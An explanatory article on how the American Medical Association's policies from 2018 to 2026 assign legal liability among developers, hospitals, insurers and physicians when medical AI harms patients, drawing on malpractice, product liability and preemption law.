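# Who should be liable when medical AI causes harm: the American Medical Association's policy

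## Background: the association, the law of medical harm, and the 2018 policy

The American Medical Association (AMA) is the largest organization of physicians in the United States. Since 2019 it has held that when artificial intelligence in health care harms a patient, liability (the legal duty to compensate the patient) should fall on whoever is best placed to know the system's risks and prevent the harm. The AMA often takes that to be the developer (the company or institution that designs and supplies the system) or the hospital or insurer that requires its use, and not usually the physician.

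The American Medical Association's liability policy proposes what the law should be. For now, an injured patient has to rely on rules that courts and Congress made for doctors, drugs and medical devices, and those rules can make the physician the easiest defendant to sue. That helps explain why a physicians' association wanted a say, although its first AI policy, adopted in June 2018, took no position on who should pay.

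### The association and its policies

According to the *Constitution of the American Medical Association* (2025), the AMA exists to advance the science and art of medicine and to improve public health. It also represents physicians, who are the ones named as defendants in malpractice suits, so its views on liability may reflect their interests.

The House of Delegates sets AMA policy. It has more than 700 voting members, according to the AMA's *House of Delegates Reference Manual* (2025). Most come from state medical associations and national specialty societies, and a smaller number come from bodies such as the military medical services. The House usually meets in June and November.

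Much of the House's business starts with the Board of Trustees, which governs the association and carries out its policy. The Board writes a report that ends in recommendations. A reference committee hears testimony from AMA members and advises the House on the recommendations, and then the delegates vote. Only the recommendations that the House adopts become policy, not the reasoning in the report.

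The 2018 AI policy went through this process. As the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence (AI) in Health Care* (2019) recounts, the committee heard "overwhelmingly supportive" testimony on the Board's Report 41 and mixed testimony on a competing resolution from the American Academy of Pediatrics. It recommended the Board's version with an added privacy safeguard, and the House agreed. The delegates sent another proposal, on funding AI in primary care, back to the Board for another year's study. The policy is numbered H-480.940, where the "H" marks a statement of position rather than an instruction to take a specific action.

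Such a policy sets the positions that the AMA's staff and officers argue for in Congress, in state legislatures and before federal agencies. Courts do not have to follow it, and neither do the state medical societies represented in the AMA's House of Delegates. In a filing with the federal election regulator, the FEC (1994), the AMA described these societies as "not bound by AMA policy decisions".

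### A missed cancer and three defendants

Suppose a woman has a CT scan of her chest. A program checks the images and marks possible tumors, and a radiologist then reads the scan with any marks in view. The program marks nothing, and the radiologist sees nothing either and reports the scan as clear. Fourteen months later the woman has advanced lung cancer, and another radiologist finds the tumor on the old images.

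Her claim against the radiologist is for malpractice, or professional negligence. She has to prove duty, breach, causation and loss, the four conditions that *Controversies in the Application of AI in Radiology* lists. Duty is easy to prove, since the radiologist agreed to read her scan. To show breach, she needs evidence, normally from other radiologists, that a reasonably competent member of the specialty would have seen the tumor. This standard of care does not require perfection. Causation may be the hardest to prove, because she must show that earlier treatment would have made a difference. If the cancer would have taken the same course anyway, she has no ordinary malpractice claim, however careless the reading.

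The program's failure to mark the tumor does not excuse the radiologist, though it bears on whether the reading was competent. The radiologist would also be at risk if the program had marked the tumor and the radiologist had dismissed the mark, because the patient's lawyer would have a record of the warning. *Leveraging law and ethics to promote safe and reliable AI/ML in healthcare* considers a similar case, in which a doctor trusts professional experience over the software's recommendation and is sued after the patient is harmed. *Defining medical liability when artificial intelligence is applied on diagnostic algorithms*, a systematic review, reports the view of Lang and colleagues that a physician may be at fault either for relying on an AI device or for failing to use one, if that choice went against the best medical practice of the time. While practice is still changing, a physician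 cannot easily know in advance which choice a court will think reasonable.

The hospital may be liable in two ways. First, it is liable for its employees' negligence, so if it employs the radiologist, proof of the radiologist's malpractice may be enough. But many radiologists are independent contractors, for whom the hospital may deny responsibility. Second, the patient can accuse the hospital of its own negligence, which lawyers call corporate negligence. She might show that it bought the program without checking how well it worked on patients like her, or that it ignored staff complaints about missed tumors.

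She would sue the developer under product liability law, which holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for defective products. She could argue that the program's design was defective, but in many states she would have to show that a safer design was feasible, perhaps a version trained on more images of small, faint tumors. She could also argue that the warning was inadequate because the developer knew, or should have known, that the program tended to miss tumors of this kind and did not tell its users. Either way, she would have to persuade a court that the defect led to her injury because a better program or warning would have changed what the radiologist did. She may also have to establish that software counts as a product, which courts have disagreed about.

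Proof is also a practical problem. The same systematic review notes that a neural network can be as much a black box to its manufacturer as to the physician, which makes blame hard to divide. It also reports a proposal from Abràmoff and colleagues for a clearer division. Creators of autonomous AI, which gives a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting its output, would be liable for harm it causes when used properly. Clinicians would remain liable when they use assistive AI, whose output they can evaluate independently. The program in this example is assistive, so under that proposal the patient's main claim would be against the radiologist.

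### The learned intermediary doctrine

The learned intermediary doctrine further limits claims for inadequate warning. Under it, a maker of drugs or devices can meet its duty to warn patients by adequately warning their physician. Courts reason that the physician knows the patient and can judge what a general warning means for that patient. The physician must then tell the patient, and malpractice and informed consent law enforces that duty.

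The doctrine protects manufacturers only against claims of failure to warn, according to *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice*. *AI in Radiology*, an article on medical responsibility, describes it too broadly, as preventing patients from suing device manufacturers directly. A patient can still argue that the design was defective or that the warning the physician received was inadequate. *Who bears liability when AI gives bad prescribing advice* also says the doctrine may still protect an AI developer when a physician stands between the tool and the patient, but adds that scholars doubt whether anyone can meaningfully mediate the output of a system whose reasoning is not visible.

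*From “assistant” to “autonomous”* takes that doubt further. The doctrine assumes that the physician is well equipped to evaluate the risk. The article argues that when a language model produces a fluent chain of invented evidence, the clinician is less able than the developer to detect the failure. The argument is strongest for systems of that kind. A radiologist can at least check the program against the scan. But she cannot tell from a single scan how often the program misses small tumors, or whether it does worse on some groups of patients, so she depends on what the developer has measured and disclosed.

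### Federal approval and state lawsuits

State law mostly governs malpractice and product liability, but federal law can override it, which is called preemption. The Medical Device Amendments of 1976 forbid states to impose any safety requirement that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal requirements for a medical device. Whether this blocks a patient's lawsuit depends largely on how the device reached the market.

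The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has two main routes for reviewing medical devices. Premarket approval is for the riskiest devices and requires the manufacturer to give reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. The more common route, 510(k) clearance, requires the manufacturer to show that the new device is "substantially equivalent" to an older one. According to figures given to Congress in 1987, the average review took 1,200 hours for premarket approval and 20 hours for clearance.

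In *Medtronic, Inc. v. Lohr* (1996), the U.S. Supreme Court allowed a patient to sue over a device the FDA had cleared. Lora Lohr needed emergency surgery when her pacemaker failed in 1990. Her physician blamed a defect in the lead, the part that carries the electrical signal to the heart. The FDA had cleared the lead in 1982, and Medtronic argued that federal law barred her suit. The Court let her design claims proceed because the clearance process "is focused on equivalence, not safety" and no federal agency had formally reviewed the lead's design for safety. Her manufacturing and warning claims also survived, because the federal rules on those matters applied generally to nearly all devices. The Court left open the possibility that general rules could preempt a claim in another case.

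Twelve years later the U.S. Supreme Court, in *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.* (2008), reached the opposite result for a device with premarket approval. Charles Riegel's doctor had used a Medtronic balloon catheter in his coronary artery, although the label advised against its use in arteries like his, and inflated it to ten atmospheres, above its rated limit of eight. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed life support and emergency bypass surgery. The Court held that premarket approval imposes requirements specific to the device, and that a state's ordinary duties of care count as additional requirements, so the Riegels could not pursue their claims. Justice Scalia wrote that a jury sees only the harm from a dangerous design, while the patients who benefited from it "are not represented in court". Justice Ginsburg, the only dissenter, replied that Congress had passed the law to protect patients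 after a series of device failures and did not mean to take away their right to sue.

According to the Congressional Research Service's *Riegel v. Medtronic, Inc.*, the bar covers claims of strict liability, breach of implied warranty, and negligence in design, testing and labeling, to the extent that such claims would add to the federal requirements. A state may still award damages when the manufacturer broke the federal rules themselves, through what lawyers call parallel claims.

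For the woman with the missed tumor, a good deal depends on how the FDA reviewed the program. If the agency only cleared it, preemption will probably not stop her design claim. Clearance is much more common than premarket approval; in 2005 the FDA cleared 3,148 devices and gave premarket approval to 32. If the program had premarket approval, she would need evidence that the developer had violated a federal requirement. She can sue the radiologist for malpractice in either case, because the statute concerns requirements for devices, not the competence of the people who use them. Oddly, the more thoroughly the FDA has reviewed a device, the more the patient's case is limited to claims against the physician and the hospital.

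### The 2018 policy

The House of Delegates considered AI at its June 7–13, 2018, annual meeting in Chicago, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Why AMA refers to ‘augmented intelligence,’ not ‘artificial intelligence,’ in new policy*. Under the five-point policy it adopted, the AMA would help set priorities for health care AI, involve practicing physicians in its design, promote high-quality, clinically validated tools, encourage education, and look into the legal questions.

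The AMA prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to "artificial intelligence". In Report 41, the Board reasoned that "augmented" was more suitable because computational methods in medicine enhance the decisions of human clinicians. The AMA enclosed the report with a letter to the National Science Foundation that October, which was published among the responses to the *Update to the 2016 National Artificial Intelligence Research and Development Strategic Plan* (2018). IBM had already made a similar choice of words in a submission to the White House.

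The Board also distinguished narrow AI, which does particular tasks such as recognizing images, from general AI, which would match people across the whole range of intelligent behavior. It relied on a forecast by three experts, who had told a congressional subcommittee in February 2018 that general AI was decades away. The Board concluded that the tools of the foreseeable future would be narrow ones that augment human intelligence.

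By 2019 the AMA was also applying the term to fully autonomous systems, including software that gives a definitive diagnosis, arguing that they too "are intended to coexist with human decision-making". The term does not determine who is legally liable, but it fits awkwardly with an effort to move liability away from physicians, because if a human always makes the decision, a court has an obvious person to blame. In explaining the term, the AMA quoted an expert who expected that "ultimately the human will be responsible for making the decision".

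Report 41 contains evidence that physicians worried about liability. The Board cited an AMA survey of 1,300 physicians in which coverage for liability was a key consideration, along with data privacy, payment and links to electronic health records. The survey covered digital health tools in general, so it cannot show what physicians thought of AI in particular. The word "coverage" also suggests that physicians were concerned about whether their insurance would protect them, which is a separate question from whether developers should pay.

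The policy is brief on liability. The AMA promises to "explore the legal implications of health care AI", such as liability and intellectual property, and to advocate for appropriate oversight by the profession and government. The announcement from the AMA (2018) has the same wording. Report 41 gives developers a responsibility to make their work transparent and reproducible, but that is a standard for good research, and the Board attached no legal consequence to it.

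The 2018 policy left open who should be liable, although people often credit it with assigning liability to developers. In its October letter, the AMA listed liability among the subjects on which it was still considering "further policy development". The Board's 2019 report, which proposed new policy, still described the existing policy as a commitment to explore the issue.

The mistake probably comes from the AMA's four-page summary *Augmented intelligence in health care* (2019), which prints the policies of both years together. The summary dates from August 2019, but its file name describes it as a summary of 2018 board policy. The promise to explore legal implications appears under the heading "Annual 2018", and the demand that developers of autonomous systems accept liability appears two pages later, under "Annual 2019".

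## 2019 to 2024: the liability rule and its revisions

The AMA went from exploring liability to taking a position on it within a year. In June 2019 the House of Delegates adopted the recommendations of Board Report 21 as policy H-480.939. Clause 7 covers liability, but most of the policy covers payment because the Board was answering the funding question that delegates had sent back in 2018.

### Clause 7

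The clause opens with a general principle, the best-positioned rule. The AMA wants liability and incentives to push the party that best knows a system's risks, and is best able to act on them, to prevent or limit harm at every stage from design to implementation. The knowledge and the ability to act may belong to different parties. For example, a developer may know how often its program misses small tumors, while only the hospital can decide to have a second radiologist read the scans. The wording allows for several responsible parties, and it includes implementation, which is mostly the work of the deployer (the hospital, practice or insurer that puts a system into use).

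The rest of the clause applies the principle to mandates, autonomous systems and secrecy. If a mandate to use AI "prevents mitigation of risk and harm", whoever issued the mandate must take all the applicable liability. The AMA opposes such mandates outright in clause 6, whether they come from insurers, hospitals or governments, so this rule covers mandates imposed despite that opposition. The Board argued that good tools spread without mandates, and that institutions had used mandates and penalties to push badly designed technology on physicians.

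The Board's reasoning went further than the text the House adopted. The Board wanted liability for required systems to fall on "the developer and/or the entity mandating use", whether the system was fully autonomous or assistive. On that view, a radiologist whose hospital made her use a tumor-marking program would have a strong claim to protection even though she reads every scan herself. The adopted clause leaves out the developer and applies only if the mandate stops someone from reducing the risk. A hospital that required the program but left her free to disregard it could argue that its mandate had not stopped anyone from reducing the risk.

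As one of its reasons, the Board warned that physicians, health systems, regulators and even developers may be unable to understand the risks of black-box systems. This is in tension with the best-positioned rule. If developers cannot understand the risks either, superior knowledge cannot fully justify making them liable. A better argument is that a developer can test and change a system without fully understanding it. The Board asked developers to monitor performance continuously, collect users' reports of problems and tell users about a clinically relevant bias as soon as they had preliminary confirmation of it.

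The last part of clause 7 concerns "gag clauses", agreements that forbid people from disclosing a system's flaws, malfunctions or harm to patients. The AMA says that nobody should pay for a system under such an agreement, and that the party who initiates or enforces it "assumes liability for any harm". Read literally, that includes harm unrelated to the hidden flaw, which makes the rule more of a penalty than a judgment about who could have prevented the injury. The rule also doesn't cover a developer who keeps quiet about a flaw without making such an agreement.

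### IDx-DR and the autonomous clause

In April 2018 the FDA authorized IDx-DR, a program that looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina that can cause blindness. Clinic staff upload photographs of the patient's retinas. If the images are good enough, the program recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in 12 months. IDx-DR was the first system the FDA designated as fully autonomous. No specialist interprets the images, and the primary care physician may not have the expertise to do so.

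The case for developer liability is unusually strong here because the physician has little basis for questioning the result. The developer had to run a preregistered clinical trial covering safety, efficacy and equity (accuracy across age, racial and ethnic groups), from which it could learn more than a clinic could from its own patients.

The developer, Michael Abràmoff, accepted the point, telling a Federal Trade Commission hearing in November 2018 that makers of autonomous AI for clinical use must assume medical liability. He and colleagues also made the proposal described earlier for dividing liability between creators and clinicians, so the testimony and the proposal are not independent support for the idea. He also had a commercial reason to take this position, since a practice might hesitate to buy a test that it could not check but would be liable for. The AMA filed comments agreeing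 that developers of autonomous systems should be liable before its House had voted on the question.

Under the clause the House then adopted, developers of autonomous systems for screening, diagnosis or treatment must accept liability "arising directly from system failure or misdiagnosis". They are to do this through measures such as medical liability insurance and terms in their contracts with users. A clinic that failed to pass on a positive result would still be liable for that mistake. The insurance matters because a small company may be unable to pay a large judgment, but the AMA set no minimum coverage. The policy also does not bind developers. The Board advised physicians to verify for themselves that the makers of autonomous or opaque systems had taken legal responsibility.

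The clause does not cover assistive tools. In 2018 the FDA also allowed the marketing of Viz.AI Contact, which texts a specialist when it detects signs of a blocked vessel in a brain scan. The specialist still reviews the scan. Only the 2019 policy's general rule applies to that program and to the one that missed the woman's lung tumor, unless someone has mandated the tool or imposed a gag clause.

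### The cheapest cost avoider

The general rule resembles a well-known idea in tort theory. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should reduce the combined cost of accidents and of preventing them, so liability should tend to fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In a 1972 article, he and Jon Hirschoff asked which party is best placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the answer. A court using this test only has to choose who should decide which precautions are worthwhile, whereas in a negligence case it has to work that out itself.

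The AMA's rule combines knowledge with the ability to act in much the same way. But the Board based its argument on physicians' experience with new technology, and its rule leaves out cost. The omission matters because several people can usually prevent some of the harm if cost is ignored.

An invented example shows the difficulty. A flaw in a program that reads scans causes 50 injuries a year, each costing $400,000. The developer can prevent 40 of them for $2 million a year. Physicians can then prevent 6 of the remaining 10 by checking the scans that the program flags as uncertain, which costs $600,000. Alternatively, they can reread every scan for $6 million.

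| Precautions | Annual cost of precautions | Annual cost of remaining injuries | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | $20 million | $20 million |
| Developer's fix | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| Fix and checks of flagged scans | $2.6 million | $1.6 million | $4.2 million |
| Fix and rereading of every scan, if it caught every error | $8 million | $0 | $8 million |

The fix prevents $16 million in harm and costs $2 million, and the targeted checks prevent $2.4 million and cost $0.6 million. Both are worth doing, so the rule applies to the developer and the physicians. After the fix, rereading everything is not worthwhile because it would cost more than all the remaining harm.

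If the developer bears all the liability, the physicians have less financial reason to make their checks unless the developer pays for them. If the physicians bear all of it and cannot get the developer to act, they may reread every scan. Rereading would be worth its $6 million cost given $20 million of injuries, although the developer could have prevented most of those injuries for a third as much. The example supports the AMA's view that developers need a strong incentive, but it does not support exempting physicians completely.

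Nobody can prevent the remaining four injuries at a reasonable cost. If the developer is strictly liable (liable without proof of fault), it pays the $1.6 million. Under a negligence rule, the patients probably get nothing. The best-positioned rule does not settle who should be liable, because it assigns liability to someone who could have averted the harm.

The Texas delegation came closer to proposing shared responsibility in a resolution for the AMA's June 2024 meeting. Developers would bear the liability inherent in their software, because physicians do not control its content. Developers, distributors and users would also each take responsibility for their own role, and physicians would still have a duty to uphold the standard of care. The resolution was a proposal to the House of Delegates, not AMA policy.

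### Discrimination by algorithm: Section 1557

Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In 2022 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) proposed to make physicians liable under this section if they "rely" on a clinical algorithm that results in discriminatory harm, according to the AMA Board report *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care* (2024). The AMA objected to the proposal.

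Jesse Ehrenfeld, then the AMA's president, explained the objection to TechNation in 2023. He said liability should go to those "best suited to mitigate the risk", which in many cases would be the developer, the software vendor, the implementer or whoever bought or licensed the technology. He also said many companies agreed that placing liability solely on the end user would "kill the market". His list can include physicians, since a doctor who owns a small practice may well be the buyer.

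HHS issued the final rule in May 2024. It requires physicians, hospitals and health systems to make "reasonable efforts" to identify discrimination by their decision tools and to mitigate the harm. According to Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care*, the rule covers only tools that bear on clinical decisions, but these include paper flowcharts for triage. The AMA supports the ban on discrimination but still opposes the new physician liability.

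The AMA's objection is weaker against the final rule than against the proposal. A practice can find out which of its tools adjust for race and stop using any that treat patients unfairly. But it usually has too few patients to measure bias itself, so it needs the developer's data. A developer that receives no federal health funding falls outside Section 1557, so the rule places a duty on the tool's users but no matching duty on that developer.

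The duty is still in force. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule, but only to the extent that they extended sex discrimination to gender identity. The court did not include § 92.210, the provision on decision tools, among those parts, and HHS confirmed in the Federal Register (2026) that the rule's other provisions remain in force.

Enforcement is less certain. Physicians and hospitals had to comply by May 1, 2025, but staff reorganization and the removal of online guidance had left HHS's intentions unclear, according to the American College of Radiology's *Scope of Practice and Prior Authorization Bills Take Center Stage*. In July 2026, HHS stopped treating unintended discriminatory effects as violations under its regulations for Title VI, an older civil rights law, according to LeadingAge's *HHS eliminates disparate impact provisions from Title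 VI regulations* (2026). That change did not repeal § 92.210, but it suggests that HHS has little interest in cases about algorithms that unintentionally disadvantage a racial group.

### The 2023 principles and the 2024 policy

In November 2023 the Board approved new principles for AI, partly in response to ChatGPT and other generative systems. In a press release, the AMA promised to work to ensure that physician liability "is limited and adheres to current legal approaches". Those two aims can conflict, because current law often makes physicians the easiest party to sue. The AMA probably wanted no new grounds for suing physicians and hoped to keep existing protections, such as state caps on damages.

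The Board took the principles to the House in June 2024. Some commenters feared that disclosing every use of AI would burden hospitals and harm patients' trust in their physicians. The Board revised its report, and the House adopted the new version on November 12, 2024, as policy H-480.931. Among other changes to its reasoning, the Board now said that developers should provide information about their products, whereas in June it had said that they "should consider voluntarily providing" it.

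The new policy repeats clause 7 and adds a test based on knowledge. According to the AMA's *Augmented Intelligence Development, Deployment, and Use in Health Care*, physicians who "do not know or have reason to know" of concerns about a tool's quality and safety should not be liable for its performance. This protection therefore excludes a physician who was unaware of the concerns but had seen facts that would have alerted a reasonable colleague.

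The protection covers only claims about the program's performance. The radiologist who missed the lung tumor could not rely on it, because the patient is suing over her own careless reading. It would do more for a physician who had reasonably acted on a result without being able to check it.

"Concerns" is also vague. A published study or a colleague's complaint might count. In the same report, the Board describes the risk that generative AI will fabricate content as "well known", so a patient's lawyer could argue that any physician using a chatbot had reason to know of it.

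A later section of the policy, on misinformation, has developers of "AI systems" accept liability for system failure or misdiagnosis, in nearly the words of the 2019 clause but without "autonomous". Read literally, this would make developers liable for assistive tools too, including a chatbot whose suggested diagnosis a physician reviews. But the AMA describes the passage as consistent with clause 7, and the policy's liability section keeps the word "autonomous". The Board gave no reason for a change, and the omission may be a drafting slip, so it is weak evidence that the AMA meant to make every developer liable.

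Both policies were still current in 2026. *Artificial Intelligence Scope of Practice* (Tyroch, 2026), a resolution for an AMA section, reprints them with clause 7 and the knowledge test intact. It also records that the House reaffirmed both in 2025.

### Disclosure and the knowledge test

What a physician has reason to know depends largely on what the developer discloses. If a developer warns that its program often misses small tumors, a radiologist who ignores the warning loses the protection of the knowledge test. The developer may also be able to use the learned intermediary doctrine as a defense, because it warned the physician. If the developer says nothing, the radiologist has a stronger defense under the test, and the patient has a better claim against the developer for failure to warn.

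This gives developers a reason to disclose, but also a reason to give physicians too many warnings. The 2024 policy lists eleven kinds of information that developers should provide before a sale, including the intended population, known limitations, details of the training data and evidence of validation. A hospital with technical staff could use all of it, but a physician in a small practice might never fully understand it and still have "reason to know" what it contains. The AMA wants disclosure to suit its users without adding to their paperwork, but it does not define adequate notice. It attached liability to gag clauses but not to a failure to disclose. When developers don't disclose, it only advises buyers to consider carefully whether to use the tool.

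The AMA also warns physicians that, under current law, saying they did not know or understand a system "will likely weaken a defense" in a malpractice case, and that using a tool whose developer has not been transparent will probably increase their risk. A patient could accuse a physician of negligent selection for choosing a tool without evidence of clinical validation, or for using it on patients it was not designed for. The knowledge test is a proposed change to the law, and a physician who mistook it for current law could badly misjudge their risk.

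For a short time, federal rules have made some of the necessary information available. Since January 2025, certified health record software that offers a predictive tool, such as a sepsis alert, has had to give users 31 "source attributes", according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026). These "model cards" include who built and funded the tool, its known risks and how well it performs. Ehrenfeld had supported the plan in 2023, saying physicians received very little information about the AI in their record systems. The AMA still thought the plan too limited because it regulated the makers of record systems and not AI developers in general. It did not cover, for example, a chatbot that a physician opened on her phone.

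The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), the HHS office that runs the certification program, proposed ending the model card requirement in December 2025, citing a lack of demonstrated clinical utility, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The requirement had then been in effect for less than a year, which left little time to demonstrate utility. Model cards may also be more useful in purchasing decisions and lawsuits than in clinical care. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reports that the final rule of October 26, 2026, is much less sweeping than the proposal, but it still eliminates the model card requirement.

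They remain mandatory for a few more weeks. ONC published the rule on October 28, and most of it takes effect on December 27, with a few amendments following on January 1, 2027, according to ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026). After that, physicians will depend more on what they or their employers can negotiate. A large hospital system can refuse to buy a tool without this information, but a small practice has less leverage. Physicians who learn less about a tool's faults would often be better protected under the AMA's knowledge test, though by the AMA's own account they are probably more exposed in court today.

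## 2024 to 2026: whether physicians can keep control of AI without bearing the liability

The November 2024 policy that limits physicians' liability also gives them the final decision. With few exceptions, the AMA wants medical decision making to include a qualified human who is "capable of intervening or overriding the output of an AI model". The AMA uses "qualified human" to mean a licensed physician who could provide the same service without the AI.

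The best-positioned rule assigns liability to whoever knows about a risk and can act on it. A physician with the authority to override any AI output can act on the risk, and is often the last person who can do so before the patient is affected. One objection to combining the two positions is that if physicians insist on this authority, it is hard to see why someone else should be liable when they use it badly.

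The AMA has continued to insist that physicians keep control of AI. In August 2026, it and the Digital Medicine Society published a framework on the profession's future. The AMA's *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine* (2026) states that the technology changes but the physician's core responsibilities do not. Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) lists clinical judgment and stewardship of AI among those responsibilities. "As it is today, physicians have to be in the loop," the AMA's chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios.

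### The medical boards' answer

In April 2024 the Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the agencies that license and discipline physicians, issued *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. The guidance places responsibility for the use of AI chiefly on the physician. A physician who follows an AI recommendation should be able to give a clinical rationale, and one who departs from it should document why. Following the AI without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well.

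This emphasis partly reflects the boards' powers, which cover license holders but not software companies. The boards also handle discipline, not compensation, so a physician could have to explain her decisions to her board while a developer pays the patient. But a patient's lawyer would probably quote the guidance in a malpractice case as evidence of what the profession expects.

Concentrating liability on the physician can also discourage good uses of AI. In a 2019 article in *JAMA*, the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen pointed out that the law judges physicians by the standard of care, so the legally safest way for them to use AI is to confirm what they would have done anyway. A physician who follows an unusual recommendation takes a legal risk even when the recommendation is good. The boards' demand for a rationale gives physicians another reason to be cautious.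 Caution may be sensible with a chatbot, but it would defeat the purpose of a program meant to notice what physicians miss.

### What an override can prevent

The AMA's best reply is that the power to override an AI system is of little use when the physician has no reason to do so. *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports the AMA's example of a system that recommends a plausible treatment based on incomplete laboratory results or an outdated diagnosis. The physician may be unable to verify those inputs. Legal and medical experts also worry that triage software could underestimate how sick a patient is without the attending doctor knowing.

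This reply largely succeeds for autonomous AI, because a primary care physician who gets a result from a retinal screening program has no reading of her own to compare it with. Whether it succeeds for assistive AI depends on whether the physician can see the evidence. The radiologist who missed the lung tumor had the scan in front of her, whether or not the program marked it.

Even so, AI can make a reviewer less accurate. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues tested this in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), where 27 radiologists read mammograms along with ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced readers gave the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and about 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced readers' accuracy fell from about 82% to about 45%, even though they had all the evidence they needed and were free to disagree.

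The experiment doesn't clearly favor either side. It suggests that a hospital can't make a faulty program safe just by having a physician review its output. But deferring too readily to a machine is also the kind of carelessness that malpractice law exists to discourage, and a radiologist can guard against it by reading the scan before she looks at the program's marks. *AMA Survey* (Pennic, 2026) reports that 81% of physicians surveyed by the AMA used AI professionally, up from 38% in 2023, and that 88% were concerned about skill erosion. If their skills do erode, physicians' final say over AI will become a weaker safeguard.

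Another reply is that many physicians are employees and cannot refuse a tool their hospital has chosen. This applies to both kinds of AI, but a hospital can require a radiologist to use a program without requiring her to agree with it. The argument is much stronger if the hospital also gives her so many scans that she has no time to disagree, or penalizes her for disagreeing.

Insurers can apply similar pressure through payment. A resolution prepared for the August 2026 meeting of the Kentucky Medical Association (2026) addresses insurers that tie administrative benefits to the use of their algorithms. One such benefit is "gold card" status, which typically exempts a physician from seeking the insurer's approval in advance. Under the resolution, the insurer and its software vendors would share equal malpractice liability for resulting harm. An insurer whose algorithm steers or overrides a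 physician's judgment would also have to meet the same standard of care as a physician. The resolution goes further than the AMA's 2019 clause on mandates because it treats financial pressure as a form of control.

The AMA can also say that it never asked for a complete exemption. Its policy leaves physicians open to claims of negligent selection or use, and to ordinary malpractice claims. These cover most of what a physician controls with assistive AI, but less with autonomous AI, mainly choosing the tool, selecting suitable patients and acting on the result. On this reading, physicians would be liable for their own part in the decision but not for everything they had the formal power to stop, so the conflict is smaller than it first appears.

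### Physician direction and the ban on licensing

The AMA made that reading harder to defend in June 2026. Its House of Delegates told it to seek laws requiring autonomous and semiautonomous tools to "be used at the direction of the treating physician", according to Henry (2026) in *With AI increasingly part of care, transparency and quality are musts*. The tools would also have to fit into a physician-led team, have auditable data on safety and efficacy, and be subject to appropriate regulation, including on liability. In its press release, the AMA described AI as an assistive tool rather than an autonomous decision-maker.

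The case for the 2019 clause, which makes developers of autonomous systems liable for misdiagnosis, is that no physician interprets the result. But if a treating physician must direct every such system, a developer can argue that she was supervising it. That argument is weak if "direction" means only that she orders the test, as she would order a blood test from a laboratory. If "direction" means that she must oversee each result, the system is hardly autonomous, and she has taken on a duty she may be unable to perform.

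Utah has been testing the alternative in a state pilot in which a company called Doctronic uses AI to renew certain prescriptions. Doctronic announced that it had obtained malpractice insurance covering the system, which is close to what the AMA asked of developers of autonomous AI in 2019. Yet Henry notes that Whyte wrote an op-ed about the pilot in the *Salt Lake Tribune* stressing the need for "meaningful oversight" of such technology. A developer's willingness to pay for mistakes does not address the AMA's concern about who makes the decision.

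At the June meeting, the AMA also ordered a study of proposals to regulate and license AI that performs clinical functions. The AMA's *Who can be licensed as a physician?* reports that by November the association had a new policy that AI cannot hold a physician's license. The AMA presented the policy as separating tools that support health care from the practice of medicine.

Refusing to license AI rules out some ways of assigning liability, though it does not settle who is liable. A licensed system might have its own standard of care, perhaps that of a competent physician, and a patient could claim that the system fell short of it without having to prove a design defect. Because software has no money, the license would help her only if the law required a company or insurer to pay. Without a license, the system remains a product, a service or an instrument of the physician, and the patient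 has to base her claim on one of those categories.

### The October 2026 framework

On October 29, 2026, the AMA published a framework on liability for clinical AI. *AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that the framework assigns distinct responsibilities to physicians, developers and the organizations that deploy the tools. The AMA holds that physicians should not be relied on to protect patients from a tool's failures, because much of how it is built and introduced is beyond their control. In announcing the framework, the AMA said clear accountability would protect patients and support responsible innovation.

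Vaidya calls the framework an issue brief, a format the AMA had also used in December 2024 to set out its priorities for state AI laws. It is not House policy. The House had last met in June and would next meet in November, so the framework could not amend clause 7 of the 2019 policy. If the two conflict, the clause is the AMA's official position.

Dividing responsibility among three parties changes the emphasis by making it plain that physicians have a share of the liability. Clause 7 begins with a general test and then singles out mandates, autonomous systems and gag clauses, so a reader could conclude that physicians have no share. The division also gives the health system a role of its own, even when it has not mandated anything. The AMA had already described much of that role in a governance toolkit, which covers executive accountability, vendor evaluation and oversight, according to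 Fierce Healthcare's *AMA releases AI governance toolkit for health systems*. An injured patient might use the toolkit in court to show what a careful hospital would have done.

Bruce (2026) reports in *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses. An indemnification clause makes one party to a contract cover the other's legal losses. A developer might promise to cover a clinic if the software fails, which is one way to do what the 2019 policy asked of developers of autonomous AI. Or the developer might require the clinic to cover the developer's losses, so that the clinic pays for a defect it could neither see nor repair.

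Such a clause generally does not stop the patient from suing the developer, but it decides who bears the cost afterward. It can ruin a small practice, because malpractice insurance often excludes liability that a physician has taken on by contract. It also weakens the developer's incentive to fix the product. KevinMD's *Clinical AI liability lands on you, not the vendor* (2026), an opinion piece about psychiatric software, objects to terms that put all the risk of a model's mistakes on the clinician. It argues that disclaiming all liability was tolerable when software scheduled appointments, but not when software writes a suicide risk assessment. The Kentucky resolution would seek a ban on "hold harmless" clauses that put all the blame on a physician for following an insurer's mandatory algorithm.

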